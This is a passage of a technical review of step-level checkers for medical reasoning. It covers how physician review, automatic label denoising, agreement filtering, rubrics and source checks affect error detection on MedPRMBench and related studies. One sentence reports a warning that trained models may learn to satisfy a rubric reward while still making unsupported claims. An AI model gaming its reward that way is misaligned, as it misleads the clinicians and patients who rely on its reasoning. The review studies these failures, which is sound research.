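The reviewed checker correctly labels only 1.2% more of the steps in corrupted chains than the unreviewed one. In the sample that two physicians labelled separately, they changed at least 7.6% of the proposed labels. If a sixth of those changes reflected such learnable habits rather than medical mistakes, that could account for the entire net gain. A fairer test would score both checkers on chains labelled by doctors who had no part in the review and had not seen the proposed labels.

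The comparison could also understate the value of review. Both checkers trained only on questions that remained after the models' veto, so even the unreviewed data excluded the 1,600 disputed candidates. A developer who skipped review would not know which cases to leave out. If the physicians were right in most of those disputes, that developer's data would be noisier than the unreviewed data in this experiment.

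The experiment also doesn't show that physician review is the best use of the money. Both checkers trained on the same number of chains, but a team that skipped review could spend the savings on generating more chains, and nobody has compared the two options. The experiment covers only one model and one data set. It also can't separate the effect of corrected labels from that of rewritten clean chains, because review changed both.

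### Other comparisons in medicine

MedPRMBench appears to be the only published work that trains the same medical checker with and without physician review. The closest comparison, by Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, involves a model that answers questions. They examined MedCalc-Bench, a test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. GPT-4 extracted the facts for the original answers, and scripts did the arithmetic.

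By one estimate, at least 27% of the test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one item twice. A fault like that can affect every patient the script scores, so the errors it causes are systematic.

Ye and colleagues then had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answers, and kept each answer that at least four, or in some cases three, agreed on. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 4,593 cases, one rewarded for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones.

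| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on recalculated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases answered by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases with recalculated answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Physicians supplied only the 50 test answers, so this experiment shows the value of better training labels rather than physician review. But it avoids the main weakness of the MedPRMBench comparison, because the physicians worked out most of the test answers without seeing the original or recalculated ones. The second model therefore could not have scored higher simply by learning its labellers' habits.

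The 13.5-point difference probably still overstates the usual effect, because Ye and colleagues chose the 50 cases from those where the original and recalculated answers differed most. Their 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points is far too narrow for a 50-case test, in which the whole difference is about seven cases. It seems to reflect only variation between saved versions of the models. On three related medical tests, the advantage was only about one point.

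*LLM4Sweat* (Lin and Wei-Kocsis, 2025) describes a model built to advise people with hyperhidrosis, or excessive sweating. Its training included an "expert evaluation" stage, but in the experiment a language model played the part of the specialists, so the results don't show the effect of review by human experts. Adding answers from this stage to the training data raised accuracy from 82.5% to 90.0% for the larger of two models. The stage also added 40 training examples, so some of the gain could come from having more data.

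Better training labels do not always produce a better model. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* describes a model that predicts diabetes in pregnancy. The hospital records missed 14% of cases and wrongly listed 2.3% of women without the disease as having it. Correcting these labels in the training data made almost no difference to the model.

Under the formula for uniform noise, those two rates raise the threshold for a positive prediction only from 0.50 to 0.57, which may explain why the correction had no visible effect. The study also judged the model by AUROC and average precision, which depend only on how it ranks the patients, and uniform noise doesn't change that ranking. The same correction might have made a visible difference to recall at a fixed threshold. Correcting only the test labels did raise the model's average precision, which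 is a good reason to want independent test labels for MedPRMBench too.

In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology*, models that classify microscope images learned as well from automatic labels as from manual ones. When the researchers deliberately added wrong labels, a model choosing between two classes tolerated an error rate of up to about 10%. The physicians' changes to the MedPRMBench labels suggest a similar error rate, but the limit for images may not apply to reasoning steps, especially when the errors follow a pattern.

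Correcting labels also helps only if the reviewer can repair the fault. *Taurus* (2026) tested this with models that outline the aorta, the body's main artery, in CT scans. On one data set, reviewing the machine-made training labels improved the results on 33 test scans and worsened them on 3. It made no difference on another data set, where 13 of the 78 training labels had the wrong orientation and none of the available editing commands could fix that. Similarly, the MedPRMBench physicians could relabel a corrupted chain but not reword it.

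## Ways to reduce label noise with fewer physician hours

Full physician review raised the checker's error recall by about 6.5 points, but Zheng and colleagues needed 86 doctors and two readings of almost every case. Methods that need fewer physician hours either correct labels automatically or direct doctors to a small part of the work. Most depend on signs of doubt, such as disagreement between two labellers, so they are likely to miss an error that every model involved labels as correct. Rubrics and comparisons with a source text are more likely to expose such an error. None of the studies below compared its method with full review on medical step labels.

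### Training that corrects its own labels

Xie and colleagues cleaned up sampled labels in two stages. They started with 128,000 chains of mathematical reasoning, about a million steps in all, and gave each step a hard label based on eight sampled continuations.

The first stage is their check for self-correction, which brought the labels closer to the human ones. One of their chains breaks 10,101 into 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. Suppose one of eight continuations explicitly corrects this error and reaches the right answer. That single success would be enough for the false step to be labeled "correct". A second language model detects that the continuation revises the step and counts it as a failure, so the label becomes "erroneous".

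In the second stage, after a first round of training, the checker scores every step in the training data. If its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. For example, a step labelled "correct" (1) that scores 0.35 gets the new label 0.35. Xie and colleagues then retrain the checker and repeat this process for three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

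The results were tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error. Its F1 score, which differs from the two in PRMScore, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the checker finds the first error and the share of correct solutions that it passes. The last column below shows how often the checker picked a right answer from eight candidates.

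| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Right answer picked |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Self-corrections removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Labels also revised by the checker | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The 27-point F1 gain is large, but even with its improvement in picking answers, the checker only matches a majority vote, which scored 75.8% without any checker.

The second stage assumes that most labels are right, so a strong disagreement probably means a bad label. That assumption is generous here, because with the models that Xie and colleagues used for their training data, about 31% of the labels were still wrong after the first stage, as measured on human-labelled test steps.

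The assumption matters even more for systematic noise. If the labeller overlooked the missing allergy check in 10 of the 100 indistinguishable prescriptions, the checker scores all 100 at about 0.10. The 10 wrong labels are 0.90 away from that score, so the method correctly replaces them with 0.10. If the labeller overlooked it in 60, the checker scores all 100 at about 0.60. The 40 accurate "erroneous" labels are now 0.60 away, so the method replaces them with 0.60. The checker still accepts all 100 steps, and the training data no longer contain any labels marking this omission as an error.

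*SCAN* selects questions by the labelling model's self-confidence, which is the share of its complete answers to a question that are right. When self-confidence is low, sampling tends to mark sound steps as wrong, so *SCAN* keeps only questions with high self-confidence. It also softens the labels just before the apparent first error, where labelling mistakes are most common.

Suppose the model solves a question 80% of the time. The first real error in a chain is at step 5, but two of eight continuations from that step still reach the correct answer. No continuation from step 6 does, so ordinary hard labels mark step 5 "correct" and put the first error at step 6. SCAN instead scores the two steps before the apparent error by dividing each step's success rate by the model's self-confidence, which is its 80% success rate on the question. Step 5 gets 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31, which is much closer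 to the truth than the hard label. If step 4 is sound and six of its eight continuations succeed, it gets 0.75 / 0.80 = 0.94.

The rise from 19.9 to 59.1 in SCAN's F1 score overstates the benefit of denoising, because 19.9 is the base model's score when prompted as a judge, before any training as a checker. The same base model trained as a checker on Math-Shepherd's ordinary sampled labels scored 28.9, which is a fairer starting point, although its training data differed from SCAN's. A checker trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5.

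SCAN's checker scores higher but raises many more false alarms. On olympiad problems, it passes 47.8% of correct solutions, compared with 87.3% for the checker trained on human labels. It finds the first error in 44.2% of flawed solutions, compared with 35.7% for the human-label checker.

Both methods come from mathematics and need a final answer that a program can check. SCAN saves computing time by sampling continuations only for chains that end in a wrong answer, which would be risky in medicine. If a chain reaches the right answer on a question the model usually solves, it goes into the training data with every step labelled "correct". The jaw-pain chain would go in this way, including its invented X-ray. The builders of most medical data sets also want hard questions, which conflicts with the preference for questions the labelling model can solve.

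### Keeping only labels on which two methods agree

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team combined sampled labels with a model judge. They labelled 860,000 reasoning chains both ways and kept only the chains where both methods put the first error at the same step or both found no error, which was about 40% of them.

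Before filtering, the checker trained on sampled labels scored 40.1 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000 chains scored 46.5. Filtering for agreement between the two sets of labels produced a checker that was much better than the first and about as good as the second, with less training data.

The filter looks stronger in the team's released checker, which used a larger dataset. That checker scored 73.5, while the judge model that helped label its data scored 61.2 when prompted directly. The checker also found the error in 53.9% of solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, the mathematical counterpart of the invented X-ray. The checker trained on human labels found it in 38.2%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it in 3.8%.

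Agreement between two labellers is informative when they make different mistakes. The invented example below compares 100 wrong calculations with 100 skipped allergy checks, each in a separate reasoning chain. Sampling and the judge each miss 20 of the wrong calculations, independently of each other. The judge misses 40 of the skipped checks, and sampling misses all 100 because the answer to the exam question is only a drug.

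| | Wrong calculations | Skipped allergy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods miss the error: kept as "correct" | 4 | 40 |
| Both methods find the error: kept as "erroneous" | 64 | 0 |
| The methods disagree: dropped | 32 | 60 |
| Share of kept labels that are wrong | 6% | 100% |

The filter cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 6% for the calculations, but it does harm for the allergy checks. Without the filter, the judge would label 60 of the 100 steps "erroneous", and the checker would learn to flag them all. The filter discards exactly those 60, so the checker learns from the other 40 that skipping the check is fine.

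More generally, this filter can never keep an "erroneous" label on a step that doesn't affect the final answer, because sampling never gives such a step that label. A checker may still learn to recognize some of these errors from other chains. For example, an invented finding sometimes leads to a wrong diagnosis, and both methods can catch it in those cases. But skipping an allergy check rarely leads to a wrong answer on an exam question, so both methods rarely catch that error.

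Replacing the sampled labels with a second model judge would remove this weakness, but the judges may share others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Errors overlapped more among more accurate models, even when different companies made them.

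Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on what this does to a panel. They had models judge which of two answers was better and measured the average correlation, ρ, between the judges' errors. The panel of *n* judges then carries roughly as much independent information as this many separate ones:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The errors of ten judges based on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three strong models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. If two such judges were each wrong on 8% of items, both would be wrong on 0.6% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% at a correlation of 0.56.

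The errors of strong and weak models overlapped much less, with a correlation of 0.07. Agreement between a strong and a weak model would therefore be better evidence that a label is correct, but a weak judge also disagrees with many good labels, so the filter would discard more of them.

### Having doctors edit the criteria

A doctor can also decide what a judge should look for and leave the judge to assess the individual steps. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that search medical literature while answering questions. Clinicians helped write 26 yes-or-no criteria covering five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision.

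A language model then applied the criteria to 300 reasoning chains, and the team refined the list by fixed rules:

- If two criteria had a correlation above 0.70, a model merged them.
- If a criterion did not apply in more than 80% of cases, a model rewrote it.
- If chains met a criterion more than 95% of the time or less than 5% of the time, the procedure removed it.

After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits. During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged each step by the criteria relevant to it. The medical model's reward used these judgments directly, without a separate checker.

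Across seven medical tests, the smaller of two models answered 47.8% of questions correctly when trained with the rubric-based reward, compared with 41.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer. The larger model scored 61.2% and 56.5%, respectively. The models' reasoning also scored higher on the rubric, but this is weaker evidence because the same rubric was used to reward them. The main comparisons vary the rewards and the five parts of the rubric, so they don't show how much the expert's edits contributed.

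A rubric can help a judge catch an omission it would otherwise overlook, such as a missing allergy check, because a criterion can name what should be there. One criterion then covers thousands of steps. But the procedure removes criteria that nearly all chains meet, including those that would catch rare dangers. If 3% of chains skip a vital check, the other 97% meet the criterion, and the procedure deletes it as uninformative. The expert would have to notice that the criterion was missing and restore it.

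The judge must also apply the criteria correctly. *FaithMed* warns that models may learn to satisfy the rubric while still making unsupported claims. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models grading against rubrics repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of automatic judge. Jev's maker had warned that Jev might read scope and negation too literally. The language models still repeated its errors when they were told to pay attention to both, and when they were run at a high effort setting.

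### Sending doctors only some of the cases

For *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis From Computed Tomography*, Jo, Park and Sim (2026) needed to label 288,076 scan reports from a hospital in Seoul as positive, negative or uncertain for the return of a cancer and for its spread. One experienced physician labelled a small part of the reports and consulted a radiologist on ambiguous cases.

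Simple rules selected likely positives for the first round of review, and a model trained on the physician's answers selected positive and uncertain reports for the second. These two rounds covered about 2,000 samples each. The third covered 600 and included negatives. On the third-round samples, the final model matched the physician's labels 97.3% of the time for recurrence and 95.0% for spread, slightly more often than the physician's own labels had matched between the first two rounds (96.9% and 93.8%). However, the physician was reviewing the model's predictions, which may have raised the agreement.

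This order of review makes sense when positives are rare, since a random sample would contain few of them. But it could not catch errors in reports that the rules and clustering had labeled negative, because the physician did not review those reports in the first two rounds. When a radiologist later read them, 19 of 953 showed that the cancer had spread, and another 4 were uncertain. For recurrence, 1 of 486 negative labels was wrong.

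*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that selects database entries for expert review by checking them against their sources. The entries come from CIViC, a public database of cancer gene variants in which each entry cites a scientific article. For each entry, the program retrieves the five most relevant passages from the article, and a language model classifies whether they support the entry, contradict it or contain too little information to judge. The model answers three times, and the program flags the entry for an expert if any answer differs from what the entry implies.

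The model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that the team had trained on expert-labelled examples and on entries with planted errors. Given passages picked by experts, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 74% for the best commercial model without such training. Before the model could save expert time, experts had to spend considerable time assembling 1,434 pairs of claims and evidence by hand.

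Reisle and colleagues checked 90 randomly chosen entries:

| | Entries | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 4 | 28.6% |
| Not flagged | 76 | 3 | 3.9% |

An expert who read only the flagged 15.6% would have found four of the seven errors, or 57%, though with so few errors the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 84%. A larger check supports a figure in that range. Of the 245 flagged entries that an expert could assess, 91 needed attention or had already been rejected. If 3.9% of the 1,153 unflagged entries were also wrong, there would be about 45 more errors, and the flagged entries would include roughly two-thirds of the total.

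Some of the errors were plausible enough to pass earlier human review. One entry named colorectal cancer when the article was about melanoma. Such an entry looks normal on its own, so a reader needs the article to see the mistake.

### Which method would find a confident, plausible mistake?

The invented X-ray is a good test. The sentence reads well, the diagnosis is right and the label says "correct".

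| Method | Would it find the wrong label? | Doctors' work |
|---|---|---|
| Removing self-corrections | Only if every successful continuation withdraws the X-ray | None |
| Revision by the checker | Only if the checker already rejects most invented findings | None |
| SCAN | No, if the labelling model usually solves the question | None |
| Agreement filtering | It may drop the chain, but cannot label the step "erroneous" | None |
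| Rubric | Yes, if a criterion covers invented findings and the judge applies it correctly | Write and edit criteria |
| Positive and uncertain cases first | No, because the label is a confident "correct" | Review selected cases |
| Flags based on a source | Probably, because the case contains no X-ray | Review flagged cases |

Flagging steps by checking them against a source looks most promising for invented findings, since they can be compared with the patient's case. This method is less suited to omissions. A case description may not mention allergies, so nothing in it would contradict a prescription written without an allergy check. A rubric or a comparison with clinical guidelines, like the ones Med-PRM's judge retrieves, works better for omissions. A developer could use both kinds of check and send doctors any step that fails either one.

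Doctors would still need to read a random sample of the labels not selected for review, because only such a sample shows how many errors the selection misses. The sample need not be huge. Jo and colleagues checked 300 reports that a keyword filter had excluded and found no definite positives, which puts the true rate of definite positives among excluded reports below about 1.2% with 95% confidence.

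In the same study, screening 1,000 samples took more than a week, including the time to settle ambiguous ones. As a rough estimate, one reading of MedPRMBench's 14,982 candidates would take at least 15 weeks at that pace, and a second check would double that. If a program flagged 15.6% of the candidates, the rate in the random CIViC sample, and doctors read those plus 300 of the rest, one reading would take a little under three weeks.

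The real times would be longer in both cases because the scan reports had been cut to one or two sentences, while a MedPRMBench candidate contains a full case and two chains of eight or more steps. The saving of about four-fifths is a better guide than the number of weeks, but it assumes that a program could flag faulty reasoning steps as selectively as it flagged database entries.

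## Errors the checker still misses after review

Even after physician review, the checker misses nearly half of the steps that skip a prerequisite, and almost a third of those that overlook a danger or get a medical fact wrong. It misses hardly any wrong calculations. The table shows its recall for each type of error in the revised MedPRMBench. The checker's other figures below also come from that benchmark. A step with two types of error counts in both rows.

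| Type of error | Erroneous steps | Recall | Missed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped prerequisite | 1,124 | 53.4% | 524 |
| Wrong medical facts or evidence | 7,248 | 67.2% | 2,377 |
| Missed danger | 1,900 | 68.8% | 593 |
| Contradiction between steps | 1,764 | 71.3% | 506 |
| Wrong timing | 1,882 | 73.6% | 497 |
| Knowledge from the wrong context | 1,264 | 81.0% | 240 |
| Too few diagnoses | 2,135 | 84.9% | 322 |
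| Confident contradiction of the case | 1,411 | 86.3% | 193 |
| Invented finding | 3,888 | 86.4% | 529 |
| Circular reasoning | 1,044 | 91.5% | 89 |
| Needless step | 2,880 | 94.6% | 156 |
| Distraction | 1,034 | 95.5% | 47 |
| Dismissed alternative | 691 | 96.8% | 22 |
| Wrong calculation | 904 | 97.5% | 23 |

The checker has the lowest recall on skipped prerequisites, but wrong facts are so common in this test that they account for nearly four in ten of its misses.

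Training changed which errors are hard to find. Needless steps were hardest for the prompted models, but the trained checker finds almost all of them, possibly because it learned how the error-writing models phrase them. In two of the printed test chains, all four needless steps propose a medical test that "could" be done. A wrong fact about a drug has no typical phrasing, so the checker needs medical knowledge to find it.

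Some of the misses may also come from disputable labels. Doctors are more likely to disagree about whether a patient needed another check first than about whether 3.5 mm equals 3.5 cm. Zheng and colleagues do not report physicians' agreement by type of error. They also give recall by type only for the checker trained on reviewed labels, so it is unknown whether review helped the checker catch skipped prerequisites.

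### Why a missing step is harder to find than a false one

Suppose a patient needs a CT scan with contrast dye, which can harm weak kidneys, and the case gives no result for creatinine, the usual measure of kidney function. A chain could go wrong in two ways:

- "Creatinine is normal, so contrast is safe." This is an invented finding.
- "Contrast will show the blood vessels clearly, so go ahead with the scan." This skips the kidney check.

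The checker can catch the invented creatinine result by comparing the step with the case, which contains no such result. In the other chain, the sentence is true, and it would be correct if an earlier step had checked the kidneys. To flag it, the checker has to apply the rule that contrast requires a kidney check and find that neither the case nor any earlier step contains one. The checker also gives scores only at the ends of existing steps, so the label for a missing step has to go on a neighbouring step that may look sound.

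Prompted models have the same difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on notes of medical consultations. Each flawed note had a matching version without the flaw, and the judges also received the transcript. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%. Different wording and repeated votes changed how many notes the judges flagged but hardly improved their ability to tell the two versions apart.

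The gap also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to language tasks. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers the researchers had added, but noticed only 10% to 15% of the valid answers the researchers had removed.

Model judges are weakest at catching omissions, but doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. If that holds for reasoning chains, physician time may be especially valuable for labelling omissions.

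A more concrete task did help the judges. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each appeared in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single call, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions. The lead author works for Composo, an AI-evaluation company, so independent replication would be useful.

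*AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether models notice deleted text, found that models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. The "completeness" steps in Wang and colleagues' clinical-note checker serve a similar purpose, but nobody seems to have tried them with MedPRMBench.

Even the recall of 53.4% may overstate the checker's performance, because planted omissions often come with a sentence that reveals them. In the bone-marrow scarring case, the clean chain uses blood tests to rule out hemolysis, the early destruction of red blood cells. The corrupted chain replaces this step with a decision to "proceed under the assumption that hemolysis is not the primary driver".

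### Removing one type of error from the training data

Low recall may result from a lack of suitable training examples. To test this, Zheng and colleagues removed every training question whose corrupted chain contained a given type of error, and trained a new checker on the rest. For missed dangers, they removed 1,420 of the 6,870 questions.

A smaller training set could lower recall by itself, so they also trained a control checker on a set of the same size. For the control, they removed questions with similar sources, severity, chain lengths and numbers of errors, but kept nearly all the examples of missed dangers. They did the same for four other types. (Wrong facts are so common that the control could keep only about half of those examples.)

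The table shows how many percentage points higher each measure was with the examples than without them. For each error type, AUROC covers all steps in the corrupted chains that contain that type.

| Type of error kept | Recall for that type | Clean chains flagged | PRMScore | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | +20.2 | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Wrong medical facts or evidence | +10.1 | +1.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
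| Skipped prerequisite | +7.4 | +1.3 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Wrong timing | +6.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Contradiction between steps | −2.6 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Training the checker on examples of missed dangers makes it much better at finding them. The gain is smaller for skipped prerequisites, which fits the idea that omissions are hard to find for reasons beyond a shortage of examples. PRMScore barely changes in either case, so neither effect would be visible from that score alone.

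AUROC barely changes either, so the safety examples mostly affect where steps fall relative to the threshold. Suppose correct steps usually score about 0.98, and a step that overlooks a danger scores 0.7 without the safety examples and 0.4 with them. That step ranks below the correct ones in both cases, but the checker flags it only at 0.4. Missed dangers make up just over a third of the errors in the chains that contain them. Even if they accounted for the whole AUROC gain of 0.2 points, the AUROC for missed dangers alone would have risen by only about half a point.

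A developer could probably catch more missed dangers without new data, for example by flagging every step that scores below 0.8, but this would also produce more false alarms. GPT-5.4 is an example of a stricter checker. In chains that contain a missed danger, it flags 86.0% of all errors and 24.9% of correct steps, while the trained checker flags 71.4% of errors and 4.1% of correct steps.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, most chains contain several types of error, so removing the questions for one type also removes examples of others. Of the 1,487 training questions with a contradiction between steps, only nine have no other type of error. Second, the published confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for the randomness of training. In the comparison with unreviewed labels, the reviewed checker's overall recall had a standard deviation of 2.6 points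 between runs. The apparent harm from contradiction examples could easily be due to chance, but the 20.2-point gain for missed dangers is almost certainly too large for that.

Label noise that marks the missed dangers as "correct" could lower the checker's recall even further than leaving them out did, because leaving them out only withheld information.

### Does the checker read the patient's case?

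Many medical choices are wrong only for particular patients. For example, amoxicillin is a reasonable choice unless the patient is allergic to penicillin. A checker that doesn't use the case will miss such errors unless the chain reveals them.

In the question-swap experiment described earlier, Zheng and colleagues paired each chain with an unrelated question of similar length. 96.7% of the checker's decisions stayed the same, and the scores changed by an average of only 0.04.

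The swapped questions have no valid labels, because nobody relabelled the steps and a step that was correct for one patient may be wrong or meaningless for another. The experiment therefore measures how much the checker's decisions changed, but not how many were right.

An unchanged decision on an already erroneous step is not very informative, because the checker should flag that step for either patient. The X-ray in the jaw-pain chain, for example, is still invented when the patient has kidney disease. Decisions on sound chains are more informative, and the published figures imply that about 98% of them stayed the same. Since the checker had originally accepted nearly all of those steps, it kept accepting almost every step when the reasoning was about a different patient. Some of those steps are general medical statements that hold for anyone, but many refer to symptoms and test results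 that the new case does not contain.

Part of this has less worrying explanations. Chains often repeat the important facts of the case, so the checker can find some errors by comparing steps. Every chain in training came with its own question, so training never required the checker to spot a mismatch.

Decisions changed slightly more often on steps with a missed danger, where 92.7% stayed the same. The checker may rely more on the case when judging safety, since a painkiller that is dangerous for someone on warfarin may be fine for the new patient. But the checker also misses many of these errors, so more of these steps may score close to the threshold, where a small change reverses the decision. On steps that apply knowledge from the wrong context, such as an adult dose for a child, 96.6% of decisions stayed the same.

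Checkers for mathematics behave similarly. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting the question changed a checker's scores less than deleting half of the solution. When the checker chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy on four tests was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Replacing the numbers in the question changed the scores more than deleting the question, so the checker detected at least some conflicts between question and solution.

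If the medical checker makes little use of the case, wording might explain its 86.4% recall for invented findings. The word counter described earlier reached an AUROC of 75.2% without seeing any case. In the jaw-pain chain, for example, the invented X-ray "reportedly" showed a root fragment. In the blocked-nose chain, the printed step describes its own consensus statement as "fabricated", although someone may have added that word for publication.

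Wording cannot be the whole explanation, since the checker's AUROC on corrupted chains is about 95%, far above the word counter's. (The two figures cover different sets of steps.)

Small edits to the case would make a better test, because doctors could still label the result. For example, if researchers added the X-ray report to the jaw-pain case, step 3 would no longer be invented. A checker that reads the case should then accept the step, while one that relies on the step's wording would keep flagging it.

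### Using the checker to choose answers

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the checker helps other models answer exam questions. Three medical or general models with about 8 billion parameters each wrote 64 chains for every question in two sets, MedQA and MedMCQA. They used each chain's lowest step score, as before, and compared three ways of choosing the answer:

- Majority vote: take the most common answer and ignore the checker.
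- Top score: take the answer of the highest-scoring chain.
- Weighted vote: add up the scores of the chains behind each answer, and take the answer with the highest total.

If 34 chains choose answer A with an average score of 0.4 and 30 choose B with an average of 0.6, A wins the majority vote, but B wins the weighted vote by 18.0 to 13.6.

Weighted voting beat majority voting in all six combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. The largest gain amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 1,273, and only that gain remained statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Taking the top-scoring chain did worse than majority voting in five of the six combinations, by up to 5.7 points.

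Missed errors probably explain much of this difference. Suppose 24 of the 64 chains reach a wrong answer and the checker misses the mistake in three of them. Those three score about as high as the 40 sound chains, so tiny differences in score decide which chain ranks first. In a weighted vote, those three chains have little influence against the 40 sound ones.

Other medical projects combine a checker with a vote. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights the votes with a model that searches medical documents while it judges each chain. *MAPLE* (2026) uses the lowest step score because one wrong step may invalidate the conclusion. It then treats the winning answer as correct for further training, so errors that the checker misses could influence what the medical model learns.

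### Planted errors and natural ones

The answer-selection test is the only part of MedPRMBench that runs the checker on medical mistakes nobody planted, and it grades only the final answer. Med-PRM, Yun and colleagues' checker, does poorly on MedPRMBench's planted errors, but in their own test, the chains it scored highest beat majority voting. They trained it on unaltered chains written by a model, which may have prepared it better for natural mistakes. But it was also given retrieved documents and evaluated on different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

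The checker's recall also depends on who wrote the original chain. It finds 81.3% of the errors planted in expert-written chains, but only 69.1% of those in machine-written ones. Developers mostly want to check machine-written reasoning, so the lower figure is more relevant. A planted sentence might stand out more among expert-written ones. The gap is almost the same without the checker's training, since Qwen3-8B prompted as a judge finds 65.5% of the errors in expert-written chains and 54.3% in machine-written ones.

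ProcessBench tests whether a checker can find mathematical mistakes that models made on their own. The medical checker scored 55.3 on it without training on mathematical labels, while the untrained Qwen3-8B scored at most 10.8. Training on planted medical errors can therefore help a checker find natural errors in another subject.

However, success on planted errors did not predict success on these natural ones. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data, and it scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on MedPRMBench (a PRMScore of 87.2 against 86.6) but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. Llama's weaker mathematical ability could explain the difference, so a test on natural medical errors might give a different result.

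Zheng and colleagues leave that test to future work. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) reports a similar test, in which a model judge graded other models' medical calculations in stages. Its grades matched those of expert annotators 78.3% to 97.8% of the time, depending on the stage. But the judge was prompted rather than trained for the task, and calculation errors are the type that the trained checker already finds most easily. The agreement rates also do not separate missed errors from false alarms.

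Making planted errors resemble natural ones may not be enough to train a good checker. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted arithmetic errors included nearly all the mistakes the model made on its own, but training on them did not teach models to correct themselves. This is only indirect evidence, because correcting one's own work is a different task from checking a finished chain of reasoning.

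*EviGen* (2026), a system that writes explanations for clinical predictions, includes a checker trained on five types of planted error. The checker flags suspicious steps so that busy clinicians know which ones to review. If it misses the kinds of error that occur naturally, clinicians may review the wrong steps.

A threshold chosen on planted errors may not suit real text either. Fox and colleagues ran their judges on 261 notes from commercial AI systems, 87 of which had a verified omission. None of the thresholds chosen on planted errors transferred to these notes, and the single-call method had to be recalibrated on them. Developers of a medical checker would probably need some physician-labelled natural errors to set its threshold, even if all the training errors were planted.

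## What missed errors and false alarms cost

To set a checker's threshold, a developer has to decide how much worse it is to miss an error than to raise a false alarm. In medicine, a missed error is usually worse, because it can reach a patient without anyone noticing. But false alarms become a serious problem when they are frequent or when they keep good advice from a patient. No published study seems to have measured how much harm each does for a checker of medical reasoning.

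### Why a missed error seems worse

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She had recovered, her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to lessen any reaction.

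If a checker accepts Gemini's plan, the doctor sees a fluent plan with sensible-looking precautions and no warning, and the woman may get a second infusion that is worse than the first. If the checker instead wrongly flags GPT-5.5's plan, the doctor rereads it, finds nothing wrong and loses a few minutes.

The first version of MedPRMBench relies on the same argument. It states that overlooked errors may have serious clinical consequences, but it does not measure those consequences.

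MedPRMBench gives every corrupted chain a severity grade. In the revision, a fixed rule sets the grade based on the share of steps the errors changed and the pipeline's rating of how dangerous a mistake in the targeted step would be. Of the 6,500 test chains, 3,318 are Critical, 3,008 Major, 157 Moderate and 17 Minor. The top two grades cover 97.3% of the chains, leaving only 174 with milder errors for comparison.

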